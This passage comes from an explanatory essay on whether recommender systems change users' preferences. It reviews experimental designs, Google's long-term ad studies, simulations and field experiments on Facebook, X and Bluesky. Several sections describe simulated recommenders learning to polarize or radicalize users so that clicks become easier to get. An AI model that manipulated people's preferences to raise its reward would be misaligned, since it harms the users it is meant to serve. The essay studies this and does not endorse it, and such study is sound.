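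Finally, companies choose which engagement measures to keep. According to Cunningham and colleagues, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention in the long run. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, turn this kind of choice into a formal procedure. They used 307 past experiments on an industrial recommender to estimate how well the effects on various short-term measures tracked the effects on a long-term outcome. They score a short-term measure by

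$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi / \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

where $\Delta^N$ is a product change's true effect on the long-term outcome, $\Delta^P$ is its true effect on the short-term measure, and $\Xi$ is the variance of the noise in estimating the latter. The procedure then combines several measures, with the weights that give the best score.

A measure scores higher under the formula if it tracks the outcome more closely or is easier to detect. For example, a measure with a true correlation of 0.8 and as much noise as signal scores about 0.57, as does one with a correlation of 0.6 and a tenth as much noise.

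A measure chosen this way will agree with the outcome partly because the engineers dropped measures that didn't. The outcome is usually commercial, and *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) gives customer conversions and retention as examples. A company could also choose the engagement measures that best match its surveys. It would then find a closer match in the experiments it used to make the choice than in later ones. If it measured satisfaction after months of use, it would be choosing measures that match whatever preferences people had by then.

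### Four tests

Experiments could supply the numbers missing from the table of old and new feeds. To fill the top right cell, researchers would ask people still on the old policy to rate the feeds of people who have been on the new one, matching each rater with an exposed user who had similar tastes at the start. In the example, the rater would give the prank videos 1 and the exposed user would give them 5. Raters should have a few days to get used to the material, since a rating that climbs quickly may reflect discovery rather than a change in preferences.

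To fill the bottom left cell, researchers would return exposed users to the old feed and compare their ratings with those of people who had never left it. The woman would rate it 3, while people who still had her original preferences would rate it 2. This comparison can miss a large shift. If she had come to value documentaries at −1 and prank videos at 5, she would still rate the old feed 2. Collecting separate ratings for each kind of video is therefore safer.

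A third approach is to start people on the new policy at random dates, then ask early and late starters to rate the same items on the same day. News events and holidays affect both groups, so they cannot explain a difference between them. Researchers should also contact everyone assigned to either policy who has since left, and pay them to answer the same questions.

| Explanation | Unexposed users rate the new feed | Exposed users return to the old feed | Early and late starters rate the same items | Researchers follow up leavers |
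|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed | They rate it lower than exposed users do | Their ratings differ from those of people who stayed on it | A gap that grows with exposure | The gain remains |
| Good matching | They rate it as high as exposed users do | Their ratings match those of people who stayed on it | No gap | The gain remains |
| Dissatisfied users left | Lower ratings, since some raters would have left | Higher ratings, since mostly contented users remain | A gap, since more early starters have left | The gain shrinks or disappears |
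| Contented users answer more | A gap only if answering is optional | A gap only if answering is optional | A gap only if answering is optional | The gain shrinks if silent users answer too |
| Questions come right after viewing | High ratings at once, lower ones later | Their ratings match those of people who stayed on it | No gap | Leavers give lower ratings than they gave at the time |
| Company chose measures that match | They rate it as high as exposed users do | Their ratings match those of people who stayed on it | No gap | No change |

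Unhappy users leaving can look like a change in preferences in every test except the follow-up. An experimenter who skipped the follow-up could find all the expected gaps on a platform that had changed nobody's tastes. None of the four tests would confirm that the company had chosen its engagement measures to match satisfaction. To confirm that, researchers would have to test whether engagement measures the company never selected agree less well with satisfaction in new experiments.

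A reporting shift is harder to rule out, because it can also make exposed users' ratings differ from everyone else's. If these users have only become more generous, they should rate everything higher by about the same amount. In the example, the woman's ratings rise by 1 for the old feed and by 4 for the new one, and she now ranks prank videos above documentaries. Greater generosity alone would not reverse her ranking. Raters also should not see the system's predicted scores, because people tend to shift their ratings toward numbers they have just seen.

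### How Google measured user learning

Google's search advertising group has run experiments much like these, with clicks on ads as the outcome. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured whether seeing different ads for months made people more or less likely to click on ads in general.

Their method starts with a pre-period in which two random groups of browser cookies get the same ads, to check that the groups behave alike. One group then gets a changed ad system, usually for about three months, while the other stays on the existing one. In a post-period, both groups get the same system again, so any remaining difference in their behavior must come from what they saw earlier.

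Comparing the groups only during the treatment would not have been enough, because seasons and software updates can alter the immediate effect of a change by an amount larger than the slow effect on users. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model. The post-period comparison avoids the problem because the change no longer has an immediate effect.

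The disadvantage is that the answer takes months. To follow users as they changed, the researchers added a second comparison. Each day, they drew a new random sample of cookies from a large pool on the existing system and gave that sample the changed system for the day. The new sample and the long-exposed group then saw the same system, but only the long-exposed group had months of experience with it.

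These two comparisons correspond to the missing cells in the woman's table. The post-period puts exposed users back on the old system, and the daily samples give the new system to people with almost no experience of it. In both, the comparison group uses the old system over the same months, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out and only the induced change is left.

In the conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads and how the system ranked them. In each case, people's tendency to click moved gradually toward a new level, and the same learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. They attribute these movements to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users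 and the business.

Some effects can take more than a few months to appear. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that kept almost 35 million Pandora listeners in fixed groups for 21 months. The group with the most ads got more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long test would have suggested.

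The Google experiments are good evidence that months of exposure can change how people respond to an identical system, but they don't show that what people wanted had changed. Someone who has clicked on many bad ads may learn to expect bad ads, which is a change in knowledge. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a clear case of such learning on Microsoft's msn.com, where the company replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent, then fell rapidly over the following days. The researchers believe people clicked in confusion and stopped once they understood the change.

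Sadeghi and colleagues also describe the design with staggered start dates, and a simpler alternative that needs only two groups. The alternative takes the change in the treated group's average since the first period and subtracts the change in the control group's average. If the staggered design uses 14 groups and each user's behavior in different periods has a correlation of 0.5, the two-group estimate has a seventh of the variance. But it treats any growth in the policy's effect over time as user learning. In a recommender, that would include growth caused by the system getting better at predicting what people like, so the estimate can't separate changes in users from improvements in the system, which is the distinction that matters most here.

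Even the post-period method would be hard to apply to a recommender, because a recommender bases each person's feed on what they have watched. After everyone returned to the old policy, people who had watched different videos would still get different feeds. Researchers could show both groups the same videos, or personalize everyone's feed using only their history from before the experiment. They would also need to ask for ratings, since they cannot tell from clicks alone whether satisfaction has changed. Tracking accounts would be better than tracking cookies, because people who clear their cookies can end up in a different group, which makes the comparison less accurate.

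## Why a recommender might change its users' preferences

Experiments like Google's can detect a change in users, but they don't explain why a recommender would cause one. Stuart Russell offered an explanation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that social media algorithms typically maximize the probability that users click on what they see. Russell argued that the way to do this is to change people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than to show them what they already like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

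A recommender can get more clicks from users whose tastes are predictable, because it chooses what they see. Suppose one user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, while another clicks on 90 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones. If they were shown an equal mix, both would click on half of the posts. But a recommender that can predict the second user's tastes can show that user only left-wing posts and get clicks on 90 percent of them.

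zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, challenged Russell's claim on an online forum. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people in this way, but doubted that current systems did. Changing people is hard, so a system would probably gain far more by matching their present tastes. Another forum member offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on more of it.

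Both explanations predict the same feeds and the same radicalized users, but they differ on whether the change in users itself benefits the system. If it doesn't, the system will never pass over a likely click to change someone. The same forum member suggested asking whether training would still have selected a system that showed so much extreme content if that content didn't affect how predictable people were. The member guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately.

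Russell's argument also has a gap if the objective really is the probability of a click on the next item, because that objective covers only one click. The argument works only if the objective, or some other part of the training process, takes later clicks into account.

### Feedback loops

If people come to like what they see and click on, even a myopic recommender will strengthen the tastes they already have.

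Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender chooses 5 items out of 100 to show a user. The user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$ that starts between −1 and 1, and the probability of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Each showing then changes the interest by an amount $\delta$ that is fixed for that item:

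$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

The largest possible $\delta$ is 0.01. A user whose interest in an item with this $\delta$ is 1 clicks on it 73 percent of the time, so each showing raises that interest by about 0.0046 on average. At an interest of −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount. Mild likes and dislikes therefore grow into strong ones. Some items have a negative $\delta$, so clicks reduce the user's interest in them, and that interest tends to drift back toward zero.

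Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders. One knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five items. Two were standard algorithms that learned from clicks. With all three, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. The recommender with perfect knowledge changed the user's interests faster than the two that had to learn them. Even random recommendations changed the user's interests, though much more slowly.

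The remaining recommender ignored the user's current interests and always showed the items with the largest $\delta$. It changed the user fastest. Jiang and colleagues write that it also maximizes long-term engagement, but their results make this doubtful. The user's interest in some of the items it kept showing became strongly negative, so the user would hardly ever have clicked on them. To maximize engagement, a policy would also have to depend on whether the user liked an item enough at the start for its appeal to grow.

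As remedies, Jiang and colleagues recommend continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that the system doesn't show any one item too often. Video platforms add new videos all the time, but an item in the model can also be a whole category, such as cooking or politics, and people can see the same categories for years.

Consumption can also narrow without any change in taste. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender trained on behavior that its earlier recommendations influenced. As *T-RECS* (2021) describes the design, each item has a "true utility" for each user, who knows it only imperfectly and is also influenced by the item's position in the list. The feedback loop made users' behavior more alike without making them better off. A platform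 therefore can't conclude that its users' tastes have converged just because they increasingly choose the same items.

More recent simulations start from real records. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, and retrained its simulated recommenders at regular intervals. At any fixed rate of acceptance, each person's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender, even though users who accepted more recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption when compared at the end of a run. The model assumes that an accepted recommendation can influence later choices, because even choices made without the recommender depend partly on past consumption. It doesn't test whether the person's tastes have changed.

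Feedback loops can also complicate attempts to help users. In a field experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), a short-video platform sent users bedtime reminders, and late-night engagement rose by 14.75 percent. The researchers study the campaign as a case in which the recommender learns from behavior that the reminders produced.

### When the system gains from the change

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms that help clarify the forum debate. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve a system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system does it. Russell gives a reason to think an incentive to change users is present, while zdgroff doubts that current systems pursue it.

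Krueger and colleagues found that making a recommender myopic can fail to keep the incentive hidden. They built a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that optimizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and nearly all such learners did under ordinary training.

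The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the process copied them. In large populations, cooperation became common. Q-learning, a widely used method, sometimes failed even without population-based training. Three of five myopic Q-learners kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because they usually repeated their last action, they were often cooperating again when they received the reward for cooperating a step earlier, and they wrongly attributed the reward to the current action.

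Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommender tried to predict which articles people would click on. They assumed that putting an article at the top raises a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often when the top article interests them. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60 percent accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left, which also makes clicks easier to predict.

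Companies may run a similar outer process without intending to. They try out several versions of a recommender, keep the one with the best results and build the next versions from it. If one version makes people's tastes easier to satisfy during the test, it is more likely to win, even if every version is myopic. This advantage would probably be small in tests of a week or two. Longer tests are better at exposing gains that come only from novelty, but they also give changes in taste more time to improve a version's results.

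*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a recommender that directly optimizes for the long term. Its definition of tampering is close to the question raised on the forum. A system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It earns one point per click. A user consists of three click probabilities, one per source. For example, the "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages above 1, with the resulting probability capped at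 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, while centrists don't react at all. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized.

They used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. For left-wing users, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few of these got clicks, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users whose click probabilities had not appeared in training.

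This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post by 10 percent. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven would have raised that probability to its maximum of 0.75.

The effect could be much weaker and still be worth exploiting over a longer period. Showing this user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one costs 0.3 clicks on average. If there are $N$ recommendations in total and the change lasts, the first such post pays for itself when it raises the probability of later left-wing clicks by more than a fraction

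$$\frac{0.3}{0.4\,(N-1)}$$

That is 2.6 percent for 30 recommendations and only 0.025 percent for 3,000, ignoring discounting. zdgroff's point that people are hard to change is therefore less reassuring over long horizons than short ones. The point about noise still applies, since a system would need a lot of data to learn about such a small effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple baseline that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They conclude that the system learned to tamper even though other policies offered similar rewards. But about three of the baseline's ten random posts would have been right-wing, so it too would have polarized left-wing users and benefited from it. We therefore can't infer from its score how much a recommender could earn without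 polarizing anybody.

The simulation is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm will find this strategy when users react as assumed. It doesn't show that real users react this way, or that they react strongly enough to matter. Kasirzadeh and Evans called for more realistic users and longer sessions. Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), used a simulation with a continuous range of political beliefs, in which users could also quit. Some of Sparr's systems had rewards designed to encourage manipulation, so they show what an operator might do on purpose. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that tampering happens now.

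### A model of changing evaluations

Each of these simulations assumes a particular way in which users change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a more general model, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. It is the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. A DR-MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states" that the person can be in:

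$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now determines how an action affects both the world and the person. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same recommendation can receive a high reward when a person is in one state and a low reward when they are in another. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. $\theta$ can therefore change because the person has learned something, even if what they want stays the same.

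A recommender trained by reinforcement learning records each click or minute of viewing when it happens, and so under whatever cognitive state the person is in at that moment. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, it maximizes approximately

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward.

Their main example is a man called Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some or do nothing. The first time it shows them, Bob's evaluation is −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns

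$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2)$$

This is −100 for a horizon of one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, the same policy is best whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Bob would end up engaged and satisfied, and his survey answers at that point would match his viewing record.

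Carroll and colleagues use the example to define influence more precisely. A policy influences a person if the person's evaluations develop differently than they would under a policy that always does nothing. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for it influences the person. Bob's case has no influence incentive at a horizon of two, because doing nothing is also a best policy, but it has one at a horizon of three. The definition doesn't require the system to gain from the change itself. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, even a myopic objective has an influence incentive, because the best policy is to show the items the user is most likely to click, and showing any item changes the user's interests.

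Their first theorem generalizes the example. It covers cases with a finite number of states and two cognitive states, $\theta_A$ at the start and $\theta_B$ after the person changes. Actions have certain effects, a particular action at a particular point causes the change, and the person can never change back. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run, $s_0$ the starting state, $s'$ the state immediately after the change, and $\Pi_A$ the set of policies that never cause it. Suppose there is a policy $\pi$ and a positive number $\epsilon$ for which

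$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) - \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) > \epsilon$$

If the system can do better on average with the changed person than it ever could with the original one, then changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. The real-time reward therefore has an influence incentive at any such horizon. The system loses reward once, when it makes the change, and gains reward at every later step. If the change loses 100 points and then gains a tenth of a point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

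That condition is easy to meet, but the other assumptions are hard to satisfy. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone. Real people lose acquired tastes too, so a system might have to keep making sacrifices to maintain the change. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy, which a real system may never find.

The model also does not distinguish harmful changes from welcome ones. The same mathematics describes a music service that plays someone opera until they love it. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the numbers the same can make the influence seem desirable. They also compare eight objectives a designer might choose for such cases and find flaws in all of them.

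### Short and long horizons

Krueger and colleagues favored making recommenders myopic, while others had argued that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of the horizon.

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes at least 20 recommendations to change someone's mind about a subject, a system trained over a horizon of 10 can't carry out the whole strategy, let alone learn that it works. A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile, as it does with Bob, because the system has more time to recover what it loses at first.

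The third effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence benefits the system at first but harms it later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes the later harm into account. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one, but the disappointed user then trusts the service less. Suppose that clickbait earns 3 points and each later recommendation to the disappointed user earns 1, while honest recommendations always earn 2. Clickbait wins by 3 to 2 over one step, so a myopic system would always choose it. The two are equal over two steps, and clickbait loses by 5 to 6 over three.

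A company that lengthens the recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait can also strengthen the incentive to change what people want, because the system has more time to benefit from the change.

### When changed tastes lower satisfaction

The change makes Bob easier to please, but a recommender can also make people harder to please by wearing out their tastes. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). His *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarizes the article for general readers.

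The model assumes that people enjoy a style of music or film more as they become familiar with it, up to a point, and then grow tired of it. This inverted U has a long history in psychology, and *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) discusses it for repeated music listening. For example, a familiar style might be worth 2 to a listener, while a new one is worth 1 on first hearing but would be worth 3 after ten hearings. A system that compares today's responses will keep playing the familiar style, so the listener never learns to love the new one and gradually tires of the old one. Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which he thinks a modern algorithm might have dropped after weak early tests.

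Knight describes two ways for a system to fall into this trap. One system accounts for familiarity but looks only a short way ahead, so it doesn't help users develop new tastes. The other doesn't account for the effect of its own recommendations on how people respond, and treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. Its predictions can become extremely accurate, because it keeps creating the conditions in which they come true. According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), this second system eventually stops exploring. It may also alternate between a good item that people are sick of and a mediocre one, without learning that a rest would restore the good one's appeal.

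Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate prediction errors made listeners better off, because overplayed items were recommended less often and unfamiliar ones more often. Large errors made listeners worse off. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could introduce variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes.

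The model contains no data on real listeners, but it shows how a recommender could lower both engagement and satisfaction by changing a listener's tastes. A bored listener plays less music and gives lower ratings, so the two measures still agree. A company could easily mistake this for a decline in the quality of new music. A longer horizon would help here, as it does with clickbait.

Platforms may be able to offer more variety with little immediate loss of engagement or satisfaction. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction, now in use at YouTube, that increased the share of watch time going to novel videos while total watch time and short-term satisfaction stayed stable. Salvador reports that a new podcast recommender at Spotify raised discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 percent in tests with millions of users.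 Neither result shows whether people came to like the new material more as they got used to it, which Knight's model predicts they would.

### What deployed systems do

Some deployed recommenders optimize for more than the next click. Pinterest's rewards cover the rest of a session, as described earlier. Spotify's researchers have tested systems that use early signals to estimate whether someone will keep listening to a newly discovered podcast over two months. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues, who also cite 2023 work on using reinforcement learning to improve retention at a very large short-video service. Facebook has at least experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications. A commenter in the thread started by zdgroff took Facebook's choice of algorithm as a sign of some short-term planning, but could not tell whether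 a myopic algorithm would have done just as well.

These horizons are long enough to reward some changes in taste. Improved retention doesn't show that any of the systems has learned to exploit this, because better matching also brings people back. The documented case of undesirable influence by recommenders that Carroll and colleagues mention is clickbait, which doesn't require a long horizon. The simulations show that the incentive can exist and that ordinary algorithms can learn to act on it, which is a good reason to look for it in real systems.

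A platform could start by searching its logs for recommendations that the system kept making, beyond its normal exploration, even though it predicted a weak immediate response, and that raised people's response to other items later. This pattern wouldn't be expected under the simpler explanation from the forum, in which the system shows people whatever they are most likely to click on now. But discovery could also produce it. As zdgroff notes, it makes sense for a system to introduce people to a channel if they will go on to watch many of its videos, and that need not change their preferences.

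## Evidence that recommendations change what people want

Simulated users change in whatever way their programmer chooses, so only experiments on real people can show whether recommendations change them. Most experiments on recommendation feeds tested whether social media polarizes voters, so they measured political opinions rather than tastes in content. The two are related, because someone who comes to distrust a politician may start to enjoy videos that attack him. But a viewer can also develop a taste for political comedy without changing any opinion.

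### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta ran three experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, a random group saw posts in chronological order for three months while a comparison group kept the usual ranked feed. As described earlier, the chronological group spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that this group also saw 15.2 percent more political content on Facebook, 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 percent less uncivil content.

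Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarization on the issues, or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one).

The treatment was weaker than the percentages suggest. Political content made up about 13.5 percent of the average participant's Facebook feed, so the increase amounts to two more political posts per hundred. Content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 percent of the feed to about 4.4 percent.

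The other two experiments changed political exposure more. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. The other demoted posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, reducing exposure to such posts by about a third for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports no measurable effect on polarization in either experiment. Participants without reshared posts ended up knowing less about the news, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's users more broadly.

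The researchers suggested several reasons for the null results. Three months may be too short, and persuasion is hard during a heated campaign. People with chronological feeds also kept seeing posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* adds that the like-minded-posts experiment could not account for the "cumulative effects" of years of use.

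The comparison group's feed was also unusual for part of the experiment, because Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced the misinformation that the group saw. During that period, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less misinformation than usual. This matters most for their figures on untrustworthy sources, but it could also have hidden a small effect on opinions.

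### Switching on the ranking on X

All three experiments took something away from people who already used Facebook or Instagram. If the ranking had changed their opinions over the years, a few months without it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by switching a ranked feed on for some people and off for others.

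X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using, and randomly assigned each to one of the two for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 85 percent said they did so always or most of the time. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed at the start.

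Each effect in the table below compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers for political opinions mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
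| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and news combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If answers followed a bell curve, then about 53 times in 100 a random person who had switched to the ranked feed would give more conservative answers than a random person who had stayed on the chronological one. On one question, 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, against 20 percent of those who didn't. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

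The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and less than half as many posts from news organizations. People who switched to it also became more likely to follow conservative accounts. By the end, about 12 percent followed at least one, compared with 8 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think these new follows explain the asymmetry. A person who returns to a chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they followed while using the ranked one, so the ranking can still affect what they see after they switch it off.

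This would also help explain why people's politics sometimes change when they leave a service. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In a 2020 experiment, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

However, the evidence that the effects persist comes from comparing two groups of users, not from switching the same people to the algorithmic feed and back. The quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, use of X and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

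The new follows are the experiment's closest measure of taste, but they are ambiguous. Someone who follows a conservative activist may have acquired a taste for such posts, or may have discovered an account they would always have enjoyed. Either way, that one follow can alter their feed for years, even if the person doesn't change any further. The researchers also asked about life satisfaction, which did not change significantly, but they did not ask about satisfaction with the feed. We therefore know that engagement and opinions both changed, but not whether people whose opinions changed liked the feed more.

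### Slanted videos, hostile posts and mistaken norms

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with YouTube recommendations for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They found that filter bubbles, which are sets of recommendations that mostly agree with one point of view, had limited effects on polarization. The outcome is again political, and the exposure was brief, so the result is evidence against sudden radicalization more than against gradual change.

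In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward political opponents, and reranked those posts in participants' feeds in real time. This more targeted treatment altered affective polarization, which neither Meta's chronological feed nor X's own ranking had changed.

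This is probably because Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter. Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For instance, Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources but less uncivil content.

Feeds can also change what people believe about each other. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed was ranked by engagement, one was chronological, and one was designed to diversify extreme content. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content and made people worse at perceiving social norms. The diversifying feed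 reduced toxic content without hurting people's overall experience of the platform, and the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research describes it as making social media more enjoyable.

Unusually, this experiment measured both a change in users and how much they liked the service. The engagement feed made users' perceptions of one another less accurate, but there is no sign that they enjoyed the feed more as a result.

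### What the null results rule out

A null result is informative only to the extent that the experiment could have detected an effect. On X, switching the ranking on changed partisanship and affective polarization by an estimated −0.004 standard deviations (p = 0.82), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. Seven weeks of X's ranking therefore probably did not move the average user by more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. For switching the ranking off, the same calculation gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.06 for opinions on policy and news, so any move back toward liberal opinions was probably at most a quarter as large as the conservative shift from switching it on.

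These tight limits are hard to reconcile with the idea that an ordinary ranked feed turns moderate people into partisans within weeks. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, similarly concluded in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that changing the algorithm for even a few months is unlikely to change people's politics.

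Whether the limits also apply to years of use depends on how quickly the effects fade. Suppose that each seven-week period adds an effect $d$, and that a fraction $r$ of the accumulated effect survives into the next period. After many periods, the total approaches

$$\frac{d}{1-r}$$

If $d$ is 0.03, too small for the X experiment to detect reliably, and half of the effect survives each time, the total never exceeds 0.06 standard deviations. If nothing fades, five years of use adds up to 1.1 standard deviations, a very large change. An experiment that ends after a few weeks without following people afterwards cannot distinguish these cases. Pandora's long advertising experiment, described earlier, shows that a short test can miss most of an effect.

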